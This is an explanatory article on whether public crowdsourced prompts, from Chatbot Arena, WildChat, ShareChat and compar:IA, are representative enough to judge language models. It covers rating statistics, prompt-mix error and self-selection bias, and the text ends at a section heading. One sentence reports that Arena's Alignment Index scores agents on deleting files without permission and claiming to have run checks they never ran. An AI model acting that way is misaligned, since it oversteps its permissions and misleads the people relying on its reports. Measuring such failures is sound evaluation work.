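# Crowdsourced prompts as test data: are they representative enough to trust a language model evaluation?

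## How questions from the public become tests of language models

Crowdsourced prompts are requests that members of the public write to a language model on topics they choose, and that a website, public service or research study collects. A language model is a program that produces text in reply to a request; ChatGPT is the best-known product built on one. Since 2023, researchers and companies have used these prompts as test questions. They give the same prompt to two or more models, have a person or another model judge which reply is better, and combine many such judgments into a score. Someone choosing a model for a company's help desk may use the score to predict how well the model will answer the company's customers. They can rely on that prediction only if the public's prompts resemble the customers' prompts in the ways that affect the result.

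### Why evaluators turned to open-ended prompts

Older tests come with an answer key. MMLU consists of multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects, GSM-8K of arithmetic word problems, and HumanEval of small programming tasks that a computer checks by running the code. Such tests cost little to run, and anyone can repeat them. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) acknowledge both advantages in *Chatbot Arena* but identify three limitations. Questions with a key leave out most of the flexible back-and-forth of ordinary use. The question sets also stay fixed, so copies can end up in the text on which developers train their models. This is known as contamination, and it may let a model reproduce an answer it could not have worked out. Finally, many complex tasks, such as writing a condolence letter, have no single correct answer to put in a key.

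An open-ended prompt has no single correct answer, so a person or a model must judge the response. MT-Bench and AlpacaEval, two widely used fixed sets of such prompts, use GPT-4 as the judge. Researchers can write open-ended prompts themselves, but the set then contains what they imagined people would ask. A public prompt comes from someone who wanted a reply, or at least wanted to see what the model would do, and who wrote the request in their own words, often in a language the researchers do not speak. New prompts arrive every day, and developers cannot train a model on prompts that have not been written yet. The person who wrote the prompt can also judge whether the reply meets a need that only they know. However, the evaluator cannot control who writes, what they write about or whether the request makes sense.

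### One prompt's path through an arena

An arena is a site where a visitor writes a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The prompt might be a request for a two-minute wedding toast for a sister who hates sentimentality. Later arenas followed the format of Chatbot Arena, which a team led from the University of California, Berkeley, opened in April 2023.

Chatbot Arena draws two models to answer a visitor's prompt. The 2024 design favoured pairs of similar strength, because ranking closely matched models takes the most votes. The two replies appear side by side without the models' names. The visitor picks one, presses "tie" or "both are bad", or keeps chatting with both models until one seems better. Nobody has to give a score or a reason. Chiang and colleagues chose this format because visitors can pick the better of two replies without a shared grading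 rubric, which would be hard to impose on thousands of strangers.

Arena shows visitors the models' names only after they vote. According to Arena's *FAQ*, votes cast after a visitor learns the names don't affect the rankings. Chiang and colleagues also used a keyword filter to drop conversations that mentioned a model or its maker. Arena's *How It Works* still describes the same sequence, in which visitors enter a prompt, compare the responses, vote, and then see the names.

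What remains of the toast is one record with two model names and a winner. The rating comes from fitting a Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method from 1952 for paired comparisons, to all such records at once. Each language model $m$ gets a single number $\xi_m$, its coefficient, and the chance that it beats a rival $m'$ depends only on the difference between their coefficients:

$$P(m \text{ beats } m') = \frac{1}{1+e^{\,\xi_{m'}-\xi_m}}$$

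With equal coefficients, the exponent is zero and the chance is one half. If $m$ leads by 1, the formula gives $1/(1+e^{-1}) \approx 0.73$, so $m$ should win about 73 of every 100 votes against that rival. With a lead of 2, it should win about 88. To fit the coefficients, the procedure takes minus the logarithm of the probability that the formula gives each vote's actual outcome, divides it by the chance of drawing that pair, and minimizes the total over all votes. The division keeps matchups that the site shows often from counting more than those it shows rarely.

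The formula has no term for the prompt, so a vote on a wedding toast enters the fit in the same way as a vote on a database query. The resulting coefficient summarises performance over whatever prompts visitors happened to type.

The last step turns coefficients into ranks. Each coefficient has a confidence interval, a range that reflects the number of votes behind it. Since November 2025, Arena has shown each model's raw rank (its position by score) next to a rank spread (the best and worst positions compatible with all the models' intervals). The site also rescales the coefficients so that the published ratings look like chess ratings, a step that LMArena's *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models* describes as purely cosmetic. On 22 November 2026, the two highest-rated models on the text leaderboard, both versions of Google's Gemini 4, stood at 1,527 and 1,520, according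 to Arena (2026). Under the formula, a seven-point gap means that the leader would win at most about 51 of 100 votes against the runner-up.

### Replayed logs and paid participants

Many collections contain no votes. An evaluator can still make a test from a chat log, which is a stored record of conversations between users and a chatbot. The evaluator sends a user's message to the models under test, and an LLM judge (a language model that grades or compares responses in place of a person) picks the better reply. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *LMSYS-Chat-1M*, had this use in mind for their own log. About half of its conversations were with one open model, Vicuna-13B, which newer models soon outperformed, but the prompts remain useful because anyone can generate new answers to them.

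Replay works best for opening messages, because a user's second message reacts to what the old model wrote and may make little sense after a new model's reply. The judge also has to infer what the user wanted. Chiang and colleagues gave a sample of arena battles to graduate students, who checked the facts in each answer before choosing. GPT-4 agreed with these expert labels 76% to 81% of the time, depending on the labeller and the pair of models. The experts agreed with each other 90% of the time when one of the two models was much weaker and 79% when the pair was closer, so on the closer pair GPT-4 agreed with the experts nearly as often as they agreed with each other. However, Arena (2026) reported on 30 September that LLM judges prefer their own responses 70% more often than humans do.

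Arena now combines replay with live voting. In July 2026 it introduced AutoEval scores, which give a new model a provisional rating before enough people have voted on it. The system samples prompts and replies from live battles and has the new model answer the same prompts. In place of voters, it uses a reward model, which is trained on past votes to predict which reply people will prefer. In a test on more than 40 models, Arena found that AutoEval picked the better of two models over 90% of the time when their live scores differed by more than 10 points. This is good evidence that the method can forecast Arena's own ratings, but not that it can predict the preferences of other populations, because the reward model is trained on Arena's votes and judges replies to Arena's prompts.

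A third way to get prompts is to pay people to write them. Researchers already hire crowd workers on marketplaces such as Amazon Mechanical Turk to rate answers to open-ended questions, and a study can also ask participants to start conversations on subjects of their choice. The researchers then know who wrote each prompt and can decide in advance how many people of each age or country to include, which is not possible on an anonymous website. The expense of paying participants limits the size of such a study. Payment may also change the requests, because participants who have to write something on the spot may have nothing they need to know.

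### The main public collections

By January 2024, Chatbot Arena had gathered about 243,000 conversations with votes from some 90,000 users, and 77% of the conversations were in English. Visitors could use more than 50 models for free, including commercial ones, and accepted terms that let the team publish what they typed. The site later became a company called LMArena, which was renamed Arena on 28 January 2026 (Arena, 2026). By June 2026, the platform had over 700 million conversations, 82 million votes and more than 10 million visitors a month, according to its chief executive, Angelopoulos, in *$100M in eight months*.

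LMSYS-Chat-1M contains one million conversations from the same website's first five months, April to August 2023. They involve 25 models and about 210,000 internet addresses, and include both arena battles and ordinary one-model chats. Users did not register, pay or get paid. They came for the free models and for a leaderboard, which the team updated regularly to keep them coming back.

The conversations in WildChat come from people who got free use of ChatGPT through a gateway in exchange for consenting to share their logs. *SHARECHAT* (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) reports that WildChat contains 3.2 million conversations from 1.8 million users.

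Yan and colleagues instead built their collection, ShareChat, by searching the Internet Archive for public links to conversations that people had shared from five commercial services (ChatGPT, Perplexity, Grok, Gemini and Claude). They recovered 142,808 conversations dating from April 2023 to October 2025. Nearly three quarters come from ChatGPT, and 946 come from Claude. These users received nothing from the researchers. They were using an ordinary product and later decided that a conversation was worth showing to others. The collection therefore avoids the artificial setting of a research website, but it leaves out everything people kept to themselves.

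The French government runs compar:IA, an arena for the French-speaking public. Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues (2026) report in *compar:IA* that it opened in October 2024 and had received over 600,000 prompts and 250,000 votes by 7 February 2026, with 89% of the material in French. Visitors can use 104 models free of charge and without an account. After voting, they see which models answered and roughly how much energy the answers took. The site offers no payment, badges or user rankings. It provides ready-made prompts for people who cannot think of one, but fewer than 6% of queries use them. Its team also fits Bradley-Terry ratings, and advises readers to treat the resulting positions as indicative.

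### What Arena runs in late 2026

Arena began with text chat and now has separate leaderboards for images, video, documents, web search and website building, among others. On 22 November 2026, the text leaderboard had 9,241,799 votes covering 427 models. Two newer rankings don't use pairwise votes. Agent Arena, which opened on 4 June, covers sessions in which a model works through a job with tools such as a command line and a web browser. At launch, Arena scored these sessions on five signals, including whether the user marked the task a success, whether praise outnumbered complaints and whether the model tried to call a tool that did not exist. It has since revised several of the signals. One week of these sessions contained 160,480 tasks, and the largest category, code writing, made up 17.5% of them. The Alignment Index, which followed on 8 October, uses 90,000 agent sessions to compare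 27 models on failures such as deleting files without permission or claiming to have run checks they never ran.

Since September 2025, Arena has also sold evaluations to companies and model developers. It may include visitors' conversations, with identifying details removed, in public datasets and in private evaluations for the firms whose models the visitors test. Model makers can enter unreleased models under code names. Visitors get free access to expensive models in exchange for their prompts and opinions.

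### What "representative" means

A school could compare two caterers for next year's lunches by renting a stall at a street festival, letting passers-by order whatever they like, serving each person an unlabeled plate from each caterer, and counting which plates they prefer. In language model testing, the equivalent of next year's lunches is the *target use*, the population of prompts we want to learn about from an evaluation, such as one product's traffic next month. The *prompt mix* is the share of each kind of prompt in a collection, just as desserts might make up 60% of festival orders. A collection is *representative* when its mix matches that of the target use in every respect that affects the score.

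The last condition allows the festival crowd to be older and taller than the pupils, as long as it orders and judges food as they would. But equal shares of pasta and dessert are not enough if festival-goers want large spicy portions and pupils want small plain ones. Representativeness also depends on what the test is for. The same stall might be an excellent test for a caterer who plans to work at festivals.

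A site can change the mix of prompts it collects by changing its design. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), the company began turning 10% of its one-model chats into battles partway through in March 2026, and started counting those votes on 12 May. Prompts from these sessions include earlier conversation, and more of them are long, difficult or about code. In 2024 Chiang and colleagues stressed that they preset no prompts, to keep the data diverse, but by November 2026 Arena's front page offered starter tasks such as building a landing page, a dashboard or a browser game.

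### The original case for Arena's prompts

Chiang and colleagues argued that their prompts were suitable for testing language models because letting people choose their own topics yields a diverse set of fresh prompts "accurately reflecting real-world LLM applications". They supported this claim with two analyses.

One analysis measured how varied the prompts were. Software converted each prompt into a list of 1,536 numbers, with similar lists for prompts with similar meanings. It then compressed each list to five numbers and searched for groups of at least 32 similar prompts. GPT-4-Turbo named each group after reading ten examples from it. The analysis found 600 groups, including poetry, coding, mathematics and medical questions. The largest group held about 1% of the prompts, and the groups overlapped little in meaning.

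The team also tested whether the prompts could be used to distinguish a strong model from a weaker one. They took 30 prompts from each of several groups, had GPT-4 and the open model Llama-2-70b-chat answer them, and used GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. GPT-4 won 97% of the comparisons on Python game programming, 87% on running parallel processes in C and C++, 58% on travel itineraries and 53% on film recommendations. With only 30 prompts per group, the last two figures are hard to distinguish from each other or from an even split, but the gap between film recommendations and game programming is far too wide to be due to chance. A set of difficult questions that the team picked from across the groups also separated commercial models from open ones more sharply than MT-Bench did.

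These results show that the collection is varied and that parts of it are demanding, but not that it reflects real use. A varied collection can still contain few of the prompts that people usually write. To show resemblance, the team would have needed to compare its prompts with a sample from some target use, and the analysis had no such sample. This matters because, in the replay experiment, GPT-4's margin over Llama ranged from almost nothing to almost total depending on the topic. The mix of topics therefore affects the overall result, and nobody had checked that mix against anything outside the site.

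Chiang and colleagues were more careful in their discussion of limitations than in their introduction. They expected their users to be mainly hobbyists and researchers keen to try the latest models, and they warned that prompts from a public chat page might not match those that models receive in commercial products or specialised fields. Zheng and colleagues had attached a similar warning to the topic chart in LMSYS-Chat-1M. They had also explained that outside comparison was hard because companies with vast numbers of real user queries kept them private, partly for competitive reasons.

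## Why a score depends on the mix of prompts

In the replay experiment by Chiang and colleagues, GPT-4 beat Llama 97% of the time on game-programming prompts and 53% of the time on film prompts. With nine game-programming prompts for every film prompt, GPT-4 would have scored about 93% overall. With the proportions reversed, it would have scored about 57%. The models and the judge are the same in both cases, so the difference comes only from the mix of prompts, which readers of the overall score usually can't see.

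### The error from a wrong mix

Suppose every prompt belongs to exactly one type, such as coding, travel or translation. Write $p_k$ for the share of the test's prompts that are of type $k$, and $s_k$ for the score on that type, for instance the percentage of comparisons that a model wins. The overall score is the sum of share times score:

$$S_{\text{test}} = \sum_k p_k\, s_k$$

The target use has its own shares, $q_k$. If the model does as well on each type there as it did in the test, the score that the evaluator wants is $\sum_k q_k s_k$, and the error is the difference between the two sums:

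$$S_{\text{test}} - S_{\text{target}} = \sum_k (p_k - q_k)\, s_k$$

Both sets of shares add up to one, so the differences $p_k - q_k$ add up to zero. If the score is the same number $s$ on every type of prompt, the error is $s$ times zero, which is zero. A test of only coding prompts would then predict the score on travel prompts perfectly. A representative collection therefore has to match the target use only in the respects that affect the score.

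By the same formula, the error is at most the share of prompts that would have to change type to turn one mix into the other, multiplied by the gap between the highest and lowest type scores. If 40% of the prompts would have to change type and the type scores run from 45% to 55%, the overall score is off by at most four percentage points.

The formula needs care with arena data because Arena's category tags overlap. A prompt can be tagged as mathematics, problem solving and technical accuracy, so the categories' shares add up to more than one. *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards* (2026) ranks models only on the overall data for this reason. An evaluator can avoid the problem by treating each combination of tags as a separate type, or by re-sorting the prompts into categories that don't overlap.

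### A lead that reverses

Take two invented models. Model A beats model B on 60% of coding prompts and on 40% of all other prompts. A public site on which 60% of prompts are about coding gives A

$$0.6 \times 60\% + 0.4 \times 40\% = 52\%$$

of the votes, and A takes the lead. A company wants a model for an internal assistant, and only 20% of its employees' requests are about coding. There A would win

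$$0.2 \times 60\% + 0.8 \times 40\% = 44\%$$

of the comparisons and come second. On the chess-style scale that arenas publish, a win rate $w$ corresponds to a gap of $400\log_{10}\frac{w}{1-w}$ points. A leads by about 14 points on the public site and trails by about 42 in the company. That is a swing of 56 points, eight times the gap between the top two models on Arena's text leaderboard in November 2026. Every voter in this example is honest and every vote correct.

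The lead switches from one model to the other when coding makes up exactly half of the prompts. The company therefore only needs to know whether coding makes up more or less than half of its own prompts.

A skewed mix of prompts often changes the score without changing the winner. If A won 70% of coding prompts and 55% of the others, its overall result would be 64% on the public site and 58% in the company. The public score would be six points too high for the company, but A would lead under any mix. The winner can change only if A wins on some types of prompt and B wins on others. GPT-4 was ahead of Llama on both film recommendations and games, so no mix of those two topics could have put Llama in front. A reversal is most likely between models of similar overall strength, and buyers are most likely to consult a leaderboard when choosing between such models.

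### How much results vary between types

How much the mix of prompts matters in practice depends on how far the scores $s_k$ differ between types. In *Who Defines "Best"?*, Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026) analyzed 135,634 votes that arena visitors cast on 53 models between April and July 2025. They sorted the prompts into 53 categories, ranked the models within each, and compared each category's ranking with the overall ranking. They used a rank correlation, which equals 1 when two orders are identical and is near 0 when they are unrelated.

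The correlation with the overall ranking was above 0.93 for applied engineering, home maintenance, and servers and storage, so the overall ranking would serve someone with those needs well. It was 0.70 for web frontends and only 0.60 for data processing and analysis. None of the eight Claude models in the data was in the overall top 20, but three were in the top five for data processing. Minimax-m1 ranked 19th overall and first in mathematics, where it won 138 comparisons and lost 30. About 30% of all the prompts concerned software development or AI, so an overall rank in this dataset reflects one group's needs more than others'.

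In small categories, chance alone would move some models up or down the rankings. Avelar Menendez, Liu and Dai (2026), in *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification*, accounted for this by estimating a confidence interval for each model's rank. They used the same release of arena data, restricted to ten models, and fitted a Bradley-Terry model in which each model's strength depends on the prompt's tags. xAI's Grok-4 came first on prompts tagged only for specificity, with an interval that included only first place. On prompts tagged only as real-world tasks, it came ninth, with an interval from fourth to tenth. The intervals do not overlap, so chance is a poor explanation for the difference.

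Most of the other shifts were less clear, and many models' ranks had intervals six or more places wide. Some models' ranks hardly changed. ChatGPT-4o came between first and fourth in all ten categories, and Amazon's Nova between seventh and tenth. Someone choosing between those two could pick ChatGPT-4o without knowing much about the mix of prompts. The estimates are for prompts with a single tag, but real prompts often have several, so the actual differences between two sites could be smaller than estimated.

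Rankings change more when the whole test changes than when only the shares of its prompt types do. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (2026) cites rank correlations between 0.32 and 0.85 across six benchmarks for AI agents, and argues that people who deploy agents should ask whether a ranking transfers to their setting before they look at average scores. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026) found that a single model's performance also tended to fall after deployment as users' prompts moved away from the data used to train it to follow instructions. This is a correlation, but one would expect it if scores differ between types of prompt.

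### Why more votes do not help

Even the millions of votes in a large arena can't correct for a mix of prompts that differs from a user's own. In the invented example, 10,000 votes would give A 52%, with a 95% confidence interval of about one point either way. A million votes would narrow that to a tenth of a point, but the interval would still centre on 52%, while the company's figure is 44%. With 10,000 votes, the site could declare A's lead statistically significant, and the company would be more confident in the wrong choice than it would have been with 100 votes.

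The statistician Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, derived an exact expression for this kind of error. Imagine a population of $N$ prompts, of which a test contains $n$. For each prompt, let $G$ be 1 if model A would win and 0 if it would lose, and let $R$ be 1 if the prompt is in the test and 0 if it isn't. The test's average is the mean of $R \times G$ over the whole population, divided by the mean of $R$, which is $n/N$. Subtracting the population average of $G$ leaves the covariance of $R$ and $G$ divided by $n/N$. A covariance is a correlation multiplied by two standard deviations, and the standard deviation of a yes-or-no label like $R$ depends only on $n/N$. Substituting it gives

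$$\bar G_n - \bar G_N = \rho_{R,G} \times \sqrt{\frac{N-n}{n}} \times \sigma_G$$

Here $\rho_{R,G}$ is the correlation between being in the test and the outcome, and $\sigma_G$ is the standard deviation of the outcomes. The square root depends on how much of the population the test leaves out. The identity is algebraic, so it holds however the data are collected. Random sampling keeps the correlation extremely close to zero, but it can be further from zero when people choose whether to take part.

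Suppose people send a billion prompts to chatbots in some period, and a million of them reach a voting site. Suppose also that the correlation is 0.005 and the standard deviation is 0.5, its value when the two models are evenly matched. The square root is about 31.6, so the error is $0.005 \times 31.6 \times 0.5 \approx 0.079$, or about 8 percentage points. A random sample of 40 prompts has a typical error of $0.5/\sqrt{40}$, which is also about 0.079, so the million self-selected prompts estimate this average about as accurately as 40 random ones.

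A correlation of 0.005 between reaching the site and a win for A reflects a considerable imbalance when the site receives only one prompt in a thousand, even though statisticians would normally ignore a correlation that small. About 116 of every 100,000 prompts that A would win reach the site, against about 84 of every 100,000 that A would lose. The invented coding example is about as unbalanced. If the population of a billion prompts is 20% coding and the site's million prompts are 60% coding, the correlation is 0.0051.

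Collecting more prompts helps only if it brings in the people and tasks that the site has been missing. The square root gets smaller as $n$ grows, so the error would shrink if the correlation stayed at 0.005. But suppose the site grows to ten million prompts by attracting more of the same kind of visitor. Both rates rise tenfold, to 1,160 and 840 per 100,000. The correlation rises to about 0.016, which exactly offsets the smaller square root, and the error is still 8 points.

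Meng summarizes the problem as "the bigger the data, the surer we fool ourselves". The main example is the 2016 US presidential election, for which data from a large survey suggested a correlation of about −0.005 between intending to vote for Donald Trump and reporting that intention. Even with a correlation that small, answers from 1% of eligible voters, about 2.3 million people, would estimate Trump's support no better than a random sample of about 400.

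The identity has two limits when applied to language models. First, the sample has to come from the population, so the identity fits a target like "everything people ask chatbots" better than it fits one company's traffic, which may contain none of the site's prompts. The company should use the mix formula instead. Second, the correlation can't be calculated from the sample alone, because every prompt in the sample has $R = 1$. Meng could calculate it for the election only because officials later counted the votes, and an arena has no such count.

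### The vaccine surveys

Official counts do exist for vaccinations, and in 2021 they showed that two very large surveys had overestimated vaccine uptake. *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared three online surveys with the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) count of first COVID-19 doses among adults. Carnegie Mellon University's Delphi Group ran one of the surveys with Facebook and received about 250,000 responses a week. The Census Bureau's Household Pulse had about 75,000 per round, and the third survey, by the news site Axios and the polling firm Ipsos, had about 1,000.

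In late May 2021 the Facebook survey put the vaccination rate at 70%, compared with the CDC's figure of 53%, according to Harvard Gazette's *Vaccination surveys fell victim to big data paradox, Harvard researchers say* (2021). Household Pulse was 14 points too high. The Axios–Ipsos poll was about four points off in mid-May, and its confidence intervals contained the CDC's figure in 10 of 11 rounds. The Facebook survey's intervals were too narrow to see on a chart. Working backwards through Meng's identity, Bradley and colleagues found that the Facebook survey's 250,000 weekly answers in April were less informative than a random sample of ten.

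The Facebook and Household Pulse surveys overestimated vaccination because of who answered them. People without a college degree, who were less likely to be vaccinated, were underrepresented in the Facebook survey by nearly 20 percentage points. Education cannot be the whole explanation, because the Census Bureau adjusted Household Pulse for education and race and its estimate was still more than ten points too high. Ipsos had recruited its panel by post from a list of home addresses and lent tablets to people without internet access.

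The Axios–Ipsos poll was accurate because of how it recruited people, not because it was small. Its modest size only made its intervals wide enough to reflect its uncertainty. Two of three other small or medium-sized online surveys that Bradley and colleagues checked missed the CDC's figure. In Germany, *Evaluating the accuracy of survey data* compared 34 surveys with the recorded vaccination rate and found a median error of 9.8 points. For 29 of them, the gap was too large to be explained by chance. But in India, as in the United States, the larger survey was less accurate. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* found an average error of 37 points for a survey of about 25,000 people there and 14 points for one of about 2,700.

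Reinhart and Tibshirani (2021), who ran the Facebook survey, disputed the verdict in *Big data, big problems*. They agreed that the survey overestimated vaccination, but said they had designed it to detect changes over time and differences between places, which a constant bias barely affects. They ranked the 50 states by vaccination rate and compared the result with the CDC's ranking. The two agreed poorly in March, when all the states had similar rates, but the correlation had reached 0.8 by early May. In the summer, a random sample would have needed 15,000 to 20,000 people to rank the states equally well, so for this purpose the survey was worth far more than ten answers. Bradley and colleagues replied in the published version that the bias grew during the spring, so the survey exaggerated how fast vaccination was rising.

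The same dispute applies to leaderboards, which rank models much as the survey ranked states. A bias that hurts every model equally, as unusually hard prompts from arena visitors might, doesn't change the ranking. The states' ranking became reliable once the real differences between states were larger than the differences in bias. Likewise, an unrepresentative crowd can still rank a strong model above a weak one, but it can't reliably order two models of similar quality with different strengths.

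### Two prerequisites for trust

So far the examples have taken each vote at face value. To drop that assumption, let $r_k$ be the share of votes that A actually receives on prompts of type $k$ in the test, and $t_k$ the share of the target use's prompts of that type on which A's answer would really be better for the user. The total error then has two parts:

$$\sum_k p_k r_k - \sum_k q_k t_k = \sum_k (p_k - q_k)\, r_k + \sum_k q_k\,(r_k - t_k)$$

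The sum containing $p_k - q_k$ is the mix error from before. The sum containing $r_k - t_k$ is the error within types. Part of it arises because the public's prompts can differ from the company's even within a type. The public's coding prompts may be short puzzles, for example, while the company's involve long files. Dividing "coding" into narrower types would move this part into the mix error. The rest comes from prompts that make no sense and votes that don't reliably go to the better answer, and it remains however the prompts are sorted.

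Anyone who relies on a score for a particular use is therefore assuming that the prompts are representative of that use and that the data is of good quality, meaning that each prompt and verdict measures something the user cares about. Either assumption can fail while the other holds. A company could test models on an exact copy of its own traffic and still choose badly if the voters simply prefer longer answers. Experts could carefully check every answer to a set of programming puzzles, but the score would be of little use to a company where nobody would ask about such puzzles.

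*Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee, 2026) draws the same distinction, between construct validity (whether an output measures what its users say it measures) and external validity (whether the evidence carries over to the people and setting in question). One example is software that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. Eye doctors supplied the reference diagnoses, so the test measured a real condition, but a clinic still needs further evidence because its patients and cameras may differ from those in the test. In another example, an employer uses a system that accurately predicts how long employees stay in a job, and treats a low prediction as a sign of laziness. More accurate predictions would not fix that mistake, because the system does not measure diligence.

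Poor data quality doesn't always change the winner. If a fifth of voters chose at random, A's 52% would become 51.6% and its 44% would become 45.2%. Random votes move every result towards 50% but never past it, whereas a taste that voters share can change the winner. Jung and colleagues looked at mathematics prompts where two other language models, acting as judges, agreed that one competing model was right and the other wrong. Visitors picked the correct answer only 74% of the time. Some of the remaining votes were probably guesses, but voters' choices also varied with how an answer was explained, which could consistently favour one model.

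A confidence interval describes how much the score would vary if the site collected the same number of votes again from the same kinds of people about the same kinds of prompts, so it covers neither problem. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) lists three conditions for inferring behaviour in use from a test: enough data, test inputs that represent real inputs, and results that hold beyond the prompts tested. A confidence interval addresses only the first.

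An interval can leave out much of even the random variation in a score. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) broke down the variation in scores on 141 safety prompts graded by three LLM judges. Overall differences between the judges accounted for 43.8% of it, and differences between them that depended on the prompt accounted for another 16.7%. The wording of the prompts accounted for less than 0.5%. An evaluator who uses one judge and calculates an interval from the number of prompts therefore misses the largest source of variation. Adding judges would help, but they can also agree on a wrong answer, which makes the interval narrower even though the score is wrong.

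A score from an unrepresentative or careless test may still be right, since its errors may be small or happen to cancel. But without evidence that the test was both representative and careful, a reader has no good reason to expect the model with the best public score to do best in their own setting. Evidence that past scores predicted results in that setting would also justify that expectation, because it would check both points at once.

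### When a test need not be representative

Engineers crash-test cars by driving them into a wall, which hardly any owner will do, and they learn a great deal from the result. Many evaluations of language models also test unusual conditions. A stress test consists of attempts to provoke failures, and a capability test may consist of problems so hard that ordinary users never pose them. If these tests are useful, then not every evaluation needs to be representative.

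The objection is right, and both sides of the vaccine dispute accept its principle. Meng defines data quality relative to a particular purpose, and Reinhart and Tibshirani deny that any single number can rate a survey for all purposes. Whether crowdsourced prompts are representative enough to evaluate a language model depends on which of three claims the evaluator wants to make: what a model can do, which model is better for some use, or how often a failure occurs.

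Showing that a model can do something doesn't require a particular mix of prompts. If a model proves a difficult theorem once, it can prove that theorem, however rarely anybody asks. The same is true of harmful abilities. If someone gets working instructions for a dangerous weapon out of a model, the model can produce them, even if it took a thousand strange prompts. This kind of evidence depends entirely on data quality, because somebody has to check that the proof or the instructions are correct. According to Kaur, if a testing procedure has a false-positive rate of 1%, a reproduced harmful output multiplies the odds that the model has the ability by 100. Finding nothing barely changes those odds, because the test may not have included the prompt that brings the ability out.

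The mix does matter for a claim about which model is better for a particular use, unless one model wins on every type of prompt in that use and so would win in any proportions. An evaluator can check for this by comparing the models one category at a time, with enough votes in each to tell them apart. If neither model wins every category, the answer depends on the share of each type, as it did for models A and B. A test of very hard coding problems can show that A is the better programmer, but not that it is the better assistant for an office where most people want help with emails.

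Claims about how often a failure occurs need the most representative prompts. Suppose a health service's chatbot gives a dangerous answer to 5% of questions about drug doses and 0.1% of all other questions. If a tenth of the questions it receives are about doses, its overall failure rate is 0.59%. On a public collection of prompts in which 1% are about doses, the same chatbot would fail 0.15% of the time, about a quarter of the true rate. On a stress test of only dose questions, it would fail 5% of the time, more than eight times the true rate.

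The stress test is still the more useful of the two, as long as nobody mistakes its 5% for the overall failure rate. It gives a good measure of the failure rate on dose questions, the dangerous type, and the service can multiply that rate by the share of dose questions in its own records. This works only if the test's dose questions resemble the ones patients ask, and testers who disguise their requests may cause failures that patients never would.

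Measuring rare failures also takes many prompts, even when the mix is right. Kaur considers a model with no failures on 520 prompts, the number in AdvBench, a well-known set of harmful requests. If a model fails on 1% of such prompts, it has only about a one in 200 chance of passing all 520, so a run with no failures is strong evidence against a rate that high. If it fails on 0.1% of them, it will pass all 520 about 59% of the time, so the same result does little to distinguish that rate from one half as large. By Kaur's formula, it takes about 4,600 prompts with no failures to shift the odds between those two rates by a factor of ten.

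A public collection can easily supply that many prompts. With a million prompts, the evaluator in the health service's case would measure the 0.15% rate very precisely, but patients would still receive dangerous answers about four times as often.

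## Who writes the prompts and what they ask, compared with ordinary use

Companies kept their users' queries private in 2023. Since then, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft have published statistics on what people ask their chatbots, and two researchers have compared a public chat log directly with a commercial one. The public collections contain more programming, and in one case far more fiction, than an ordinary consumer chatbot receives, and fewer everyday questions about travel, cooking or home repairs. But commercial products differ so much that a collection can match one poorly and another reasonably well.

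### How contributors select themselves

To contribute, a person has to find the site, agree that other people may read what they type, and want something the site offers. Many ordinary chatbot users fail at least one of these conditions.

WildChat's free chatbot ran on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and datasets, so people with everyday requests, such as for a recipe, were unlikely to find it. Zheng and colleagues acknowledged that LMSYS-Chat-1M also drew mainly hobbyists and researchers. The French arena compar:IA probably draws younger users, because schools and universities use it widely. Pix, a national website that teaches and certifies digital skills, has added the arena to its AI course, and Termignon and colleagues expected more than 1.5 million students to use it through Pix in 2026.

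Because users must consent to publication, crowdsourced prompts leave out a good deal of professional work. A lawyer shouldn't paste a client's contract into a page whose terms allow publication, and most employees shouldn't paste in customer records. Some people do so anyway. Deng, Zhao and colleagues (2024) used the chat-log search tool they describe in *WILDVIS* and found a WildChat user who seemed to work for an immigration firm and had disclosed clients' details.

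People's prompts also depend on what the site offers. Someone who comes to an arena to compare models has a reason to ask a test question, perhaps one whose answer they already know. Someone who comes for free access may ask things they would rather not type into their own account. *Trust No Bot*, a 2024 study of what WildChat's users disclosed, suggests that the free gateway may have attracted sensitive or forbidden requests for this reason. ShareChat has the opposite bias, because people publish links to conversations they are happy to show. Yan and colleagues report that OpenAI's moderation software flagged 6.05% of users' messages in WildChat, 3.08% in LMSYS-Chat-1M and 2.9% in ShareChat. These figures are consistent with the explanation but don't prove it, since the collections also differ in date and subject matter.

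### A few heavy users can set the mix

An anonymous site usually counts every prompt equally, so one person who writes 1,000 prompts shapes the mix as much as 1,000 people who write one each. In *Trust No Bot*, Mireshghallah, Antoniak and colleagues (2024) saw this effect in WildChat when they used GPT-4 to sort English conversations by task. Story generation was the most common task in a random sample of 1,000 conversations. In a sample of 5,000 with no more than one conversation from any internet address, explanation came first and story generation fell to fifth, behind information retrieval, code generation and text editing.

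Mireshghallah and colleagues attribute the difference to a few very active users. They had also removed conversations that began with the same 20 characters as another, so the removal of repeated prompts may explain part of the change. Still, most of WildChat's users wanted something other than fiction, and anyone relying on the first sample would have concluded that they mainly wanted fiction.

A very small share of addresses can produce a large part of a log. When Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) cleaned a later and larger release of WildChat, they removed 3,099 addresses that had each produced more than 161 conversations or seemed to belong to shared networks. Those addresses were 0.17% of the total but produced 677,000 conversations, or 21% of the log. Some were probably offices or universities, so nobody knows how many people used them.

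Whether to count each person once depends on what the evaluation is for. A company estimating how many of next month's replies will be good should weight users by how many messages they send, while one estimating how many customers will be satisfied should count each customer once. OpenAI can do both for ChatGPT. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) uses one sample drawn in proportion to the number of messages people sent and another with at most six messages per person. The second kind of sample is difficult to draw from a public log without accounts. Counting users correctly also doesn't make the heavy users of a free research page resemble those of a product.

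### WildChat and Bing Copilot

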